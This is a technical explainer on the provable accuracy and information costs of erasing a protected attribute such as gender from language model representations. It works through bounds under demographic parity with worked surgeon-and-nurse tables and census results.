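# Provable costs of erasing a protected attribute from language model representations

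## What erasure removes and how its cost is measured

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, a vector called the text's *representation*, and does the rest of its computation on that vector. Representations are also useful outside the model. A company can feed them to its own small classifier to sort job applications or medical notes without training a large model. But representations contain more information than the classifier needs. For example, the representation of a professional biography can reveal the gender of the person it describes.

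*Erasure* means transforming a representation so that a predictor can no longer recover a chosen property, called the *protected attribute*, which is usually gender or race. People erase attributes to make later decisions fairer, to protect privacy when they share vectors, and to find out whether a model depends on the attribute. Erasing gender also removes some information that users want to keep, such as information about profession, because the two are correlated. Some of this loss follows from the statistics of the population and is unavoidable, while the rest comes from the particular method. A measured loss includes both, and separating them requires some definitions.

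### Screening biographies by profession

A recruiter's system that sorts online biographies by profession should not use gender. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for studying this case, and erasure researchers still test their methods on it. The dataset contains 397,340 English biographies across 28 occupations, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first sentence of each biography states the occupation, so De-Arteaga and colleagues removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, which limits the data to two genders.

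X is the representation of a biography before erasure, and Z is the representation after it. In this example, the protected attribute A is gender, and the *task label* Y, which the user wants to predict, is profession. A *probe* is a classifier trained to recover A or Y from a representation, and *leakage* is any information about A that remains in Z.

Without erasure, a classifier used for recruiting can worsen an occupation's gender imbalance. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, which sees only which words occur in a biography, correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. The researchers also removed first names and swapped the gendered pronouns, leaving the rest of each biography unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies, and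 for 12.2% with a classifier that used averaged word vectors.

### Erasing gender is different from leaving it out

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried to keep gender out of the input by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms" before training. Accuracy on occupations stayed roughly the same and the gaps between men and women narrowed, though they remained large for some occupations. The researchers then trained a probe to predict gender from the scrubbed text, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so random guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 65.5% from the words present, and a neural network reached 68.2%. Words like "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender, and so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

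More surprisingly, when the researchers gave unscrubbed text to a neural network trained without the word "she", it put more weight on "she" than a network trained with the pronouns did. The word vectors that both networks started from already encoded the connection. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, call leaving out the attribute A "fairness through blindness" and warn that correlations between A and the other inputs can still bias the result.

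One can also train the classifier not to act on gender, for instance by adding a penalty to its training objective for decisions that differ between groups. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, contrast such penalties with their own approach, which applies the fairness requirement to the representation itself. The difference matters when more than one person uses the vectors, because a penalty constrains only the classifier trained with it. The vectors can still reveal as much about gender as before, and the penalty doesn't protect against what the next person trains on them.

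Erasure changes the vectors, so it restricts everything computed from them. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used linear method, argues that a model can use an attribute only if its outputs carry information about it, and that the outputs can carry no more information than the vectors they come from. If no classifier in some family can predict the attribute from the vectors better than a constant guess, the model cannot use the attribute either, provided the family is expressive enough compared with the model. This approach does not require retraining the model or inspecting its weights. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) distinguishes post-hoc erasure, which edits the vectors without changing the model, from methods that fine-tune the model until its vectors stop revealing the attribute. Both count as erasure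 here because both require that the vectors not reveal the attribute.

### Origins

Zemel and colleagues started the line of work on fair representations with a division of labour in mind. An impartial party would build the representation, and vendors would then train whatever classifiers they liked on it. Their method assigns each person, with certain probabilities, to a small set of prototypes, and training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

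- the difference between the two groups in how often people land on each prototype
- the squared error in reconstructing the original data from the prototypes
- the prediction error on the task label

The largest difference between the sexes on any prototype was 0.0027 on a dataset of 45,222 people, where the task was to predict high income. Five years later, in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) considered third parties whose aims the representation's builder does not know, and trained the representation against an adversary.

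Work on removing gender from language representations began separately, with word embeddings, which give every word in the vocabulary one fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", computed the difference within each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among those differences. They then set the component along that direction to zero for words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and kept it for words such as "queen". They also made each neutral word equally distant from both members of pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather". Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before these changes and 6% after them. Bolukbasi and colleagues credit a 2015 post by B. Schmidt with a simpler and more radical version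 of the idea, which removed gender from the embedding entirely.

That success depended on the test. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, trained a nonlinear classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000. It predicted the original bias with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the untouched vectors. The debiased vectors had no component left along the gender direction, but "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so the classifier could use a word's neighbours to predict its original bias.

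A claim of erasure has to name the predictors it covers. *LEACE* defines a representation as *guarding* an attribute against a class of predictors if none of them predicts the attribute better than the best constant guess. *Linear guardedness* covers only linear predictors, which add up weighted coordinates. *Nonlinear guardedness* covers all predictors and amounts to *unconditional independence*, which means that the representation Z has the same distribution in every group. *Conditional independence* requires Z to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same task label. If the label is occupation, the vectors for female surgeons must be distributed like those for male surgeons, but the vectors for women overall may still differ from those for men if more women are nurses. Vectors that match across the two groups overall can also still reveal gender among surgeons,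 so neither condition implies the other.

### The quantities on a two-group table

The theorems about erasure use a few statistical quantities, all of which can be computed from a small invented population. This population has 1,000 biographies, half of women and half of men, and each is of a surgeon or a nurse.

| | Surgeon (Y = 1) | Nurse (Y = 0) | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (A = 0) | 150 | 350 | 500 | 30% |
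| Men (A = 1) | 350 | 150 | 500 | 70% |
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members with a positive label, P(Y = 1 | A = a). The *base-rate gap* is the difference between the groups:

|0.7 − 0.3| = 0.4

With more than two professions a single difference no longer describes the gap, and *total variation distance* takes its place. In words, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For two distributions P and Q over a list of labels, the formula is

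d(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where the sum runs over the labels. In the table it gives ½ · (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, the same number as before, as it must with two labels.

*Demographic parity* requires a classifier's predictions Ŷ to be statistically independent of A. With two labels this means that it says "surgeon" equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A perfect classifier fails the parity test because it labels 30% of the women and 70% of the men as surgeons. Labeling everybody a surgeon passes, but makes 500 mistakes. A classifier can pass with only 200 mistakes by labeling 250 people from each group as surgeons. These are all 150 women who are surgeons, 100 women who are nurses, and 250 of the 350 men who are surgeons. The classifier needs access to gender to choose people this way. If it had only their profession, it could satisfy parity only by ignoring it.

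*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a variable with probabilities p(y) it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

in bits. Profession in the whole table is an even split, so H(Y) = 1 bit, and H(A) is 1 bit for the same reason. Within either group the split is 30 to 70, which is a little more predictable: H(Y | A) = 0.881 bits. *Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty about one variable when the other becomes known:

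I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A) = 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits

A small leakage in bits can still allow quite useful guesses. For example, someone who knows only a person's profession, and guesses "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for every nurse, is right 70% of the time. It therefore matters whether a paper reports leakage in bits or as guessing accuracy.

The 70% also shows that some inference about gender is possible from the label alone, without any representation. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this imputation and separate it from conditional leakage, which is what the vector reveals about A among people with the same label. They studied image embeddings, but the distinction also applies to text. For two labels and two groups, they compute the highest AUROC that the label alone allows, where AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group ranks above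 a random member of the other, with ties counting half. This maximum is one half plus half the base-rate gap, or 0.7 in the table. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured their 65.5% on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. Occupation therefore gave the probe no information about gender, and its whole advantage over chance came from the rest of the text.

He and colleagues point out that after linear erasure, an optimally fitted linear probe must score exactly at chance on the data used to fit the eraser. Because this is true by construction, it provides no evidence about new data. Even on new data, a probe that scores at chance rules out only information that the probe could have found.

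### Three different costs

Reports that erasure "hurts performance" can refer to any of three losses, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Task loss is the increase in error on one label that the user has named in advance. The plain measure is the share of wrong predictions. The other common measure is H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about profession that remains for someone who has the erased vector. As Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, explain, it equals the lowest average cross-entropy (the standard training loss for classifiers) that any predictor can reach from Z, and it splits as

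H(Y | Z) = H(Y) − I(Y; Z)

The first term does not depend on the eraser, so it is enough to track I(Y; Z). Zhao and colleagues plot each possible representation as a point on a plane, with I(Y; Z) on one axis and the leakage I(A; Z) on the other. The ideal point, which has all the information about Y and none about A, is unattainable whenever the base rates differ.

Information loss is measured over the whole original vector because users may not yet know what they will need from it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures the information that remains as I(Z; X), the mutual information between the original vector X and the edited vector Z, and treats this generality as the difference between erasure and learning a representation for one task. *LEACE* uses the average squared distance between X and Z as a geometric proxy, and finds the smallest edit that achieves linear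 guardedness. A more practical check is to test the representation on a second task. When Zemel and colleagues took a representation they had trained for predicting income and used it to predict age, accuracy fell by less than 7% while the difference in decisions between men and women fell by more than 97%.

The table shows that task loss and information loss can differ widely. If Z contains only the profession, task loss is zero, but everything the vector held about schooling, location or experience is lost, and Z still leaks 0.119 bits about gender. Conversely, if every surgeon is a man and every nurse a woman, erasing gender completely removes the profession too, even if schooling and experience are fully preserved.

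Capability loss is a drop in the whole model's performance, measured with general benchmarks on tasks that may be unrelated to A or Y. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran an early check on their word vectors, scores on two word-similarity tests went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the analogy score stayed at 57.0. But fixed word vectors are an easy case. Inside a running language model, an edited vector becomes the input to the next layer, and *LEACE* includes a procedure that erases the attribute at every layer in turn. The final score then depends on how all the later computation responds to the edits, so it cannot be determined from the base rates or I(Z; X).

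The *excess loss* of a method is its measured loss minus the proven minimum, which makes sense only if both are the same kind of loss. For task loss in the table, suppose a classifier could tell surgeons from nurses perfectly before erasure. Zhao and Gordon proved that under demographic parity the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the base-rate gap, which here means at least 200 mistakes for two groups of 500. If the best classifier on the erased vectors satisfies parity and makes 260 mistakes, the excess loss is 60 mistakes per 1,000 biographies.

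## The smallest possible loss on one task under demographic parity

The minimum of 200 mistakes in the surgeon-and-nurse example follows from a theorem that Zhao and Gordon proved in 2019. The theorem assumes only two groups, two labels and a classifier that satisfies demographic parity, so it holds regardless of how the classifier works or how much data its makers had.

### The error bound and its proof

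Write p₀ and p₁ for the base rates of the two groups, and Err₀ and Err₁ for the share of each group that the classifier labels wrongly. Under demographic parity,

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The proof takes three steps.

1. Within group 0, compare the share of people whose true label is positive, p₀, with the share that the classifier labels positive, r₀. Each mistake shifts r₀ by one person, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel. The two shares therefore differ by at most the error rate: |p₀ − r₀| ≤ Err₀. In the same way, |p₁ − r₁| ≤ Err₁.
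2. Demographic parity means that r₀ and r₁ are equal. Call their common value r.
3. By the triangle inequality, going from p₀ to p₁ directly is never longer than going by way of r. So |p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁| ≤ Err₀ + Err₁.

In the example, 30% of the women and 70% of the men are surgeons, but the classifier has to label the same share of each group as surgeons. If that share is 50%, it mislabels at least 20% of the women and 20% of the men. If the share is 30%, it can label every woman correctly but must mislabel at least 40% of the men. Any share between 30% and 70% gives the same minimum total of 40 percentage points. A share outside that range gives a larger minimum, such as 60 points at a share of 80% (50 for the women and 10 for the men).

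If the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.4, at least one of them must be 0.2 or higher. In general, under parity, the higher of the two error rates is at least half the base-rate gap. In the 2022 journal version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon compare this to an uncertainty principle, because a classifier that satisfies parity must make large errors on at least one group when base rates differ.

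No larger bound would hold in general. In Zhao and Gordon's example, the label and the attribute coincide, so the gap is 1. A classifier that gives everyone the same label satisfies parity. It is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, so its total error is also 1. The journal version also constructs an optimal randomised classifier under parity from the best unconstrained classifiers.

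The theorem is about predictions, but it also applies to erasure. If the representation Z has the same distribution in both groups, so does anything a classifier computes from Z, and every such classifier therefore satisfies parity. Erasure is the stricter requirement, because a classifier can satisfy parity while the underlying vectors still reveal gender, but for a single task the smallest possible loss is the same under both. The prediction of the best classifier that satisfies parity can replace the vector as the new Z. This one-bit representation is independent of gender and allows the same decisions.

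### The experiment on census data

Zhao and Gordon tested the theorem on records from the 1994 US census, with 30,162 people for training and 15,060 for testing. The task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rate was 31.0% among men and 11.3% among women, so under exact parity the error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 19.7%.

They trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict income, then trained it again with an adversary, a second network trained to predict gender from the last hidden layer. The training objective rewarded the main network for increasing the adversary's error, and a weight set how much this counted relative to predicting income. The parity gap in the table is the difference between how often the network predicted a high income for men and for women.

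| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Error rose as the parity gap shrank, and Zhao and Gordon take this as agreement with their theory. This is a weak test because the theorem alone did not require any increase. The network without an adversary already had a total error of 27.5%, well above the 19.7% minimum. At least some of that difference arises because the census answers do not fully determine income.

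In the last two rows, raising the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the parity gap by only 0.4 points but added 6.5 points to the total error. The base rates were the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the increase. Most of it looks like excess loss from very strong adversarial training. Predicting a low income for everybody achieves exact parity with an overall error of about 24.6%, and the most heavily debiased network was less than five points better than that.

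The sums and differences that Zhao and Gordon report also give the error for each group. Without the adversary, the error was about 19.5% for men and 8% for women. With the adversary at its highest weight, it was about 23.6% for men and 12.4% for women. The error rose by about four points in both groups, although it started much lower for women.

### How much label information can survive

Error rates count only final decisions. Many users want a probability instead, for example to rank applicants, and for them the relevant loss is H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains after erasure. Zhao and colleagues found the minimum of this loss too. They assume that the original vector X determines both the label and the attribute, so any later uncertainty comes from the erasure. Among all representations Z that are independent of A, the largest possible label information is then

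max I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − |p₀ − p₁| · H(A)

In the example this is 1 − 0.4 · 1 = 0.6 bits. Erasing gender completely therefore removes at least 0.4 of the 1 bit of information about profession.

This loss is more than three times the mutual information between gender and profession, which is only 0.119 bits. The loss can never be smaller than the mutual information, but it can be larger, even though one might expect erasing gender to remove only the information the two share.

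The bound follows from the concavity of entropy, which means the entropy of a weighted average of probabilities is at least the weighted average of their entropies. Let s be the share of men in the population. For each value z of the representation, let u be the probability that a woman with that value is a surgeon, and v the same probability for a man.

1. Since Z is independent of gender, seeing z does not change the probability s that the person is a man. The probability that the person is a surgeon is therefore (1 − s) · u + s · v.
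2. Suppose that v is at least as large as u. The same probability can then be written as a weighted average of the numbers 0, 1 and s: (1 − v) · 0 + u · 1 + (v − u) · s. The weights 1 − v, u and v − u add up to 1.
3. Concavity now gives a lower bound on the uncertainty about profession at z. A probability of 0 or 1 has no entropy, and a probability of s has entropy H(A), so the uncertainty is at least (v − u) · H(A). If u is larger than v, the same argument works with 1 − s in place of s, and the bound is |v − u| · H(A) in both cases.
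4. Average over all values of z. Because Z has the same distribution among women as among men, the average of u is the women's base rate p₀ and the average of v is the men's base rate p₁. The average of |v − u| is at least the difference between these averages, so H(Y | Z) ≥ |p₀ − p₁| · H(A).

Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives the bound on I(Y; Z). Zhao and colleagues prove the same inequality with a longer argument. They add an independent random number so that the label is a deterministic function of gender, Z and that number, and then measure the region where the label must equal the attribute.

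The concavity proof also describes the best possible Z. Step 3 holds with equality only if u and v are always 0 or 1, and step 4 only if v − u never changes sign. So for each value of an optimal Z, the people with that value are all surgeons, all nurses, or split by gender, with all the men surgeons and all the women nurses.

### Matching ranks reaches the limit

Ranking people within each gender produces such a Z. One list contains the women, with the surgeons first and the nurses after them, in random order within each profession. A second list orders the men the same way. Z replaces each person's vector with their relative position in their own list, so a woman a fifth of the way down the women's list gets the same Z as a man a fifth of the way down the men's. Positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both lists, so Z carries no information about gender.

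With 500 women and 500 men, the lists line up like this:

| | First 30% | Middle 40% | Last 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 150 surgeons | 200 nurses | 150 nurses |
| Men | 150 surgeons | 200 surgeons | 150 nurses |

A position in the first or last 30% determines the person's profession. In the middle band, which runs from one base rate to the other, profession and gender coincide. Z carries no information about gender, so it carries none about profession there either. The band holds 40% of the people and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each, so the average uncertainty across everyone is 0.4 bits. A classifier can do no better than guess in the band, so it gets half of the people there wrong, for an overall error rate of 20%.

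Zhao and colleagues construct the same optimum in the opposite direction. They draw Z uniformly between 0 and 1 and the attribute independently of Z, then make the label positive whenever Z is below the base rate of the person's group.

The table also shows why the loss is so much larger than the mutual information. Someone who knows both Z and the person's gender can work out the profession exactly, even in the middle band, so Z still contains all 0.881 bits about profession that gender alone leaves open. But a classifier that sees only Z can use just 0.6 bits, because some of the information in Z is useful only in combination with gender. Erasing an attribute therefore removes more than the attribute's own contribution.

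Ranking is hard to use in practice because it needs every person's true profession and gender, which an eraser would have to compute from X without error. It also discards everything in the vector except what bears on this one label. But it proves that the minimum can be reached, so if a method erases gender completely and loses more than 0.4 bits on this population, another transformation of the same vectors loses less.

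On the census data, Zhao and colleagues compared four learned representations with their limit, which allows a representation to keep up to 0.628 of the roughly 0.8 bits of information in the income label. A plain neural network kept 0.216 bits about income and leaked 0.092 bits about gender. An adversarially trained network kept 0.202 and leaked 0.068. The two simpler methods, a logistic regression score and a linear map, kept less about income and leaked more about gender than either network.

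Zhao and colleagues conclude that all four are strictly suboptimal. But erasure can't explain why the plain network, which wasn't trained to erase gender, was already missing almost three quarters of the label information. The limit assumes that the vector determines the label, and census answers fall well short of determining income. Comparing the two networks is more useful. Adversarial training lost 0.014 bits of information about income and removed about a quarter of the leakage.

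### Unequal groups and who bears the errors

The factor H(A) in the information bound depends on the sizes of the groups. It is largest when they are equal and shrinks to zero as one group disappears. The sum Err₀ + Err₁, on the other hand, counts both groups equally whatever their sizes. To get a bound on the overall error rate, weight each group's error by its share of the population. Neither weight is below the smaller group's share, so

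overall error ≥ (smaller group's share) · |p₀ − p₁|

Suppose the 1,000 biographies belong to 100 women and 900 men, with the same base rates of 30% and 70%. The minimum overall error falls from 20% to 0.1 · 0.4 = 4%. The minimum loss in bits falls from 0.4 to 0.188 because H(A) is now 0.469.

Matching ranks still reaches both minimums. The middle band now contains 40 women, all nurses, and 360 men, all surgeons. A classifier that minimizes mistakes labels everyone in the band a surgeon. It makes 40 mistakes in 1,000, all about women, so the error rate is zero for men and 40% for women.

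The overall minimum is so low because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, a classifier can achieve parity by making more errors on the smaller group, and those errors hardly affect the average. Zhao and Gordon also warn that overall error can stay small while the error for a minority is large.

A classifier could avoid this outcome with the same Z by tossing a coin for each person in the middle band. On average it would mislabel 20 women and 180 men, so the error rate would be 20% in each group. That is the lowest possible rate for the worse-off group, but it means 200 mistakes instead of 40. Both classifiers satisfy parity, and in both cases the two error rates sum to 40%. Whoever trains the classifier can choose between them, but standard training minimises average loss, so it favours the one that puts all the errors on women. Erasure that reduces overall accuracy by only four points can therefore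 leave a 40% error rate in a group that makes up a tenth of the data.

In the census data, women were 32.7% of the sample, so the minimum overall error under parity is 0.327 · 0.197, or about 6.4%. These minimums are measured against the recorded labels, which may be biased. They also assume exact parity, and the minimum is lower if parity holds only approximately.

### More labels, more groups and numerical targets

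The biography dataset has 28 occupations rather than two. The proof of the error bound barely changes, since Zhao and Gordon already wrote it in terms of total variation distance. Choose any set of occupations. Within one group, the share of people who truly belong to the set and the share that the classifier puts in it can differ by at most the error rate, because only mislabelled people count towards one share and not the other. The largest such difference over all sets is the total variation distance between true and predicted labels. This distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so for two groups and any number of labels,

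Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ d(P(Y | A = 0), P(Y | A = 1))

overall error ≥ (smaller group's share) · d(P(Y | A = 0), P(Y | A = 1))

Take three professions with these shares:

| | Surgeon | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Men | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The distance is ½ · (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3. A classifier that satisfies parity therefore has an overall error of at least 15% when the groups are equal in size, and at least 3% when they are split 10/90. Dividing the professions into nurses and everyone else gives the same distance of 0.3. In general, the bound for many labels equals the largest two-label bound from any division of the labels into two sets.

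Professions have no natural order, so we pair people instead of ranking them. We match women with men in proportion to the size of each group, so that as many pairs as possible share a profession. Here 70% of the pairs can do so: 30% are both surgeons, 20% both nurses and 20% both teachers. In the remaining 30%, the woman is a nurse and the man is a surgeon or a teacher. For each person, we let Z record the woman's profession and the man's profession in their pair, but not which of the two the person is.

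This Z has the same distribution in both groups. It determines the profession of everyone in a matching pair, and for everyone else the uncertainty about profession equals the uncertainty about gender. The loss is therefore 0.3 · H(A) bits. No representation independent of gender can do better, because the concavity argument for surgeons and nurses also works for pairs of professions. Zhao and colleagues' formula therefore keeps its form for two groups and any number of labels, with the total variation distance replacing the base-rate gap. A classifier that always guesses the profession of the pair's member from the larger group also reaches the minimum overall error.

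With three or more groups, the minimum loss depends on more than one distance. The classifier must give every group the same distribution of predictions, and the best one is as close as possible to all the groups' label distributions at once. Zhao and Gordon found no formula for this minimum in their journal version, but they show that a linear program computes it efficiently.

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves the corresponding bound for tasks whose target is a number, such as a salary, again under parity and without noise. The bound uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart two values are, not only on whether they differ. For a single number, the simplest version of this distance is the average difference between people at the same rank in their respective groups. If men earn $5,000 more than women at every rank, the average absolute errors for the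 two groups must sum to at least $5,000.

For squared error, Zhao and colleagues prove that the smallest possible loss is at least the variance in the target that a linear regression on the attribute explains. If gender explains 10% of the variance in salaries, no predictor using a gender-free representation can explain more than the other 90%.

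## The assumptions behind the bound and the objections to them

The smallest possible accuracy losses calculated so far apply when the vector determines the label, predictions satisfy parity exactly and the recorded labels are correct. In practice, often none of these conditions holds. When biographies are too vague to determine the label, parity may require no further loss of accuracy. Partial erasure reduces accuracy less than complete erasure does, and parity can improve accuracy when the recorded labels are biased.

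### When the vector leaves the label uncertain

Some biographies are vague, so even the original vector leaves doubt about a person's profession. The lower bounds on total loss still hold, because the proofs for error rates and for bits assume only that the predictions, or Z, are independent of gender. But erasure may cause less of that loss, since some of it existed before erasure.

Zhao and colleagues disagree in a footnote. They write that if the vector does not determine the label, the bound will also involve the error that no classifier can avoid, but that |p₀ − p₁| · H(A) is an additional loss "in either case". A vector of random numbers is a counterexample, because erasing gender from it removes no information about profession. In the surgeon-and-nurse population, such a vector leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about profession before any erasure. An additional 0.4 bits would bring the total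 to 1.4, but uncertainty about a label with two values cannot exceed 1 bit.

Another footnote in the paper refers readers to an appendix for the case without this assumption. The appendix covers only numerical targets, and its formula does not support the claim either. For squared error, the additional cost is at least

Cov(E[Y | X], E[A | X])² / Var(E[A | X])

where E[Y | X] and E[A | X] are the best predictions of the target and the attribute from the original vector. If the vector says nothing about the target, E[Y | X] is the same for everyone. The covariance is then zero, and so is this minimum.

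For labels, the total bound guarantees only an additional loss of |p₀ − p₁| · H(A) − H(Y | X) bits, and nothing if that number is negative. It is negative for the plain neural network that Zhao and colleagues trained on census data, because the network's representation left about 0.59 bits of uncertainty about income and the bound requires only 0.18. Erasing gender from that representation might still increase that uncertainty, but this bound does not prove that it would.

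### The exact minimum for noisy data

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives the lowest possible error under parity for noisy data with any number of groups and labels.

1. Give each person a score s, the probability that they are a surgeon given their vector and their gender.
2. Calling this person a surgeon is wrong with probability 1 − s, and calling them a nurse is wrong with probability s. If surgeon counts as 1 and nurse as 0, the chance of a mistake is the distance between the score and the chosen label.
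3. Suppose the classifier must call a share q of a group surgeons. It has to move everyone in the group from their score to 0 or 1, with a share q ending at 1. The smallest possible average distance is the Wasserstein distance between the group's scores and these labels.
4. Parity requires the same q in every group, so choose the q with the smallest average distance, weighting each group by its size.

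As a formula,

minimum error = min over q of Σ wₐ · W(rₐ, q)

where wₐ is the share of group a in the population, rₐ is the distribution of its scores and W is the Wasserstein distance. Mathematicians call a distribution that minimises such a sum a *Wasserstein barycenter*, a kind of average of several distributions. Here it must put all its weight on definite labels. If the vector determines the label, every score is already 0 or 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance, and the formula gives the earlier minimum of 200 mistakes.

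To see what noise changes, keep the same base rates but let 400 of the 1,000 biographies be ambiguous, with even odds between surgeon and nurse:

| | Clearly a surgeon | Ambiguous | Clearly a nurse | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 200 | 250 | 30% |
| Men | 250 | 200 | 50 | 70% |

With no fairness requirement, the best classifier gets half of the ambiguous cases wrong, making 200 mistakes. A classifier can satisfy parity by calling all the ambiguous women surgeons and all the ambiguous men nurses. It then labels 250 people in each group as surgeons and still makes 200 mistakes. The theorem's minimum of 200 holds, but requiring parity does not increase the number of mistakes.

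Erasure still loses information. The best gender-free representation again matches people by rank, this time after ordering each group by score. For a fifth of the people, this matches two clear surgeons or two clear nurses. For everyone else, it matches a clear case with an ambiguous one, which leaves a 75% or 25% chance of being a surgeon and 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty rises from 0.4 bits to about 0.65. This loss of about 0.25 bits affects someone who needs probabilities but not someone who needs only decisions. It is also less than the 0.4 bits listed in the footnote as an additional cost.

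Zhao and Gordon showed that without noise, parity can be achieved with no loss of accuracy exactly when the base rates are equal. Xian and colleagues give an example with noise in which parity reduces accuracy even though the base rates are equal. In terms of biographies, suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and a third of each group are surgeons and the rest are nurses. The men's biographies reveal their profession, but the women's contain no information about it. The best unconstrained classifier gets every man right and calls every woman a nurse, so it violates parity and is wrong about a third of the women. The best classifier under parity calls a random third of the women surgeons and is wrong about four ninths of all women, which raises overall error from 16.7% to 22.2%. Parity requires no loss of accuracy if the scores have the same distribution in both groups, which is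 a stronger condition than having the same average.

These minimums apply to classifiers that can use gender. A classifier that sees only the vector cannot go below them, but it can match them if gender can be determined from the vector. For numerical targets, *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* proves that parity adds less error for a predictor without access to the attribute than for one with access. The predictor without access has more error before parity is imposed, so its final error is not necessarily lower.

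With squared error, there are no cases like the one in the table, where parity adds no error. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) shows that the predictions of the best fair predictor also solve a barycenter problem, here between the two groups' original predictions. As Xian and colleagues point out, the best numerical prediction is always unique, whereas an ambiguous biography allows two equally good labels. Parity therefore increases error whenever the groups' best predictions have different distributions.

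Nobody knows the true scores in practice, so a classifier has to estimate them. Xian and colleagues prove that when estimated scores are adjusted to satisfy parity, the error exceeds the minimum by at most the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities, summed over the labels. Part of a measured loss can therefore come from poor scores. They also tested their method on the occupation labels in Bias in Bios, using vectors from the language model BERT. The method reduced the differences between men and women but did not reach exact parity. They suspect a shortage of data, since the method needs more examples when there are many labels or one group is small.

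### When some of the attribute remains

Practical methods rarely achieve exact parity. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of the two groups that a classifier labels positive. The path from one base rate to the other now has a third part, the difference between r₀ and r₁:

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − p₁|

The first and last terms are at most the two groups' error rates, so

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − |r₀ − r₁|

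The minimum total error is the base-rate gap minus the parity gap. With base rates of 30% and 70%, a classifier that labels 45% of the women and 55% of the men as surgeons can bring the total down to 0.3, or 150 mistakes in 1,000 instead of 200. If it labels 30% and 70%, the minimum is zero.

Zhao and Gordon derived this relaxed bound but did not compare it with their census results. The comparison looks like this:

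| Weight on the adversary | Minimum sum of the two error rates | Measured sum |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.8% | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 29.5% |
| 50 | 16.9% | 36.0% |

Between the first row and the row with a weight of 5, the minimum rises by 15.7 percentage points but the measured sum rises by only 2. Uncertainty in the census data probably offset much of the added loss, as the ambiguous biographies did. The table also shows a problem with subtracting this minimum from a measured loss. The network without an adversary would have an excess loss of 26.7 points, and the one with a weight of 5 only 13. Most of those 26.7 points must have a cause other than debiasing, since that network had none. On noisy data, the minimum from the barycenter formula is a better baseline.

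The relaxed bound concerns one classifier, but the maker of a representation wants a guarantee for every classifier that others might train on it. Zhao and Gordon get one by measuring the difference between the vectors themselves. No classifier's predictions can differ more between the groups than the vectors do, so

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ d(Y₀, Y₁) − d(Z₀, Z₁)

where d is total variation distance and the subscripts mark the label and vector distributions of the two groups. The second distance has a concrete meaning. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women, the best possible probe guesses gender correctly with probability ½ + ½ · d(Z₀, Z₁). If it scores 60%, the distance is 0.2, and the minimum total error in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A trained probe may understate this distance.

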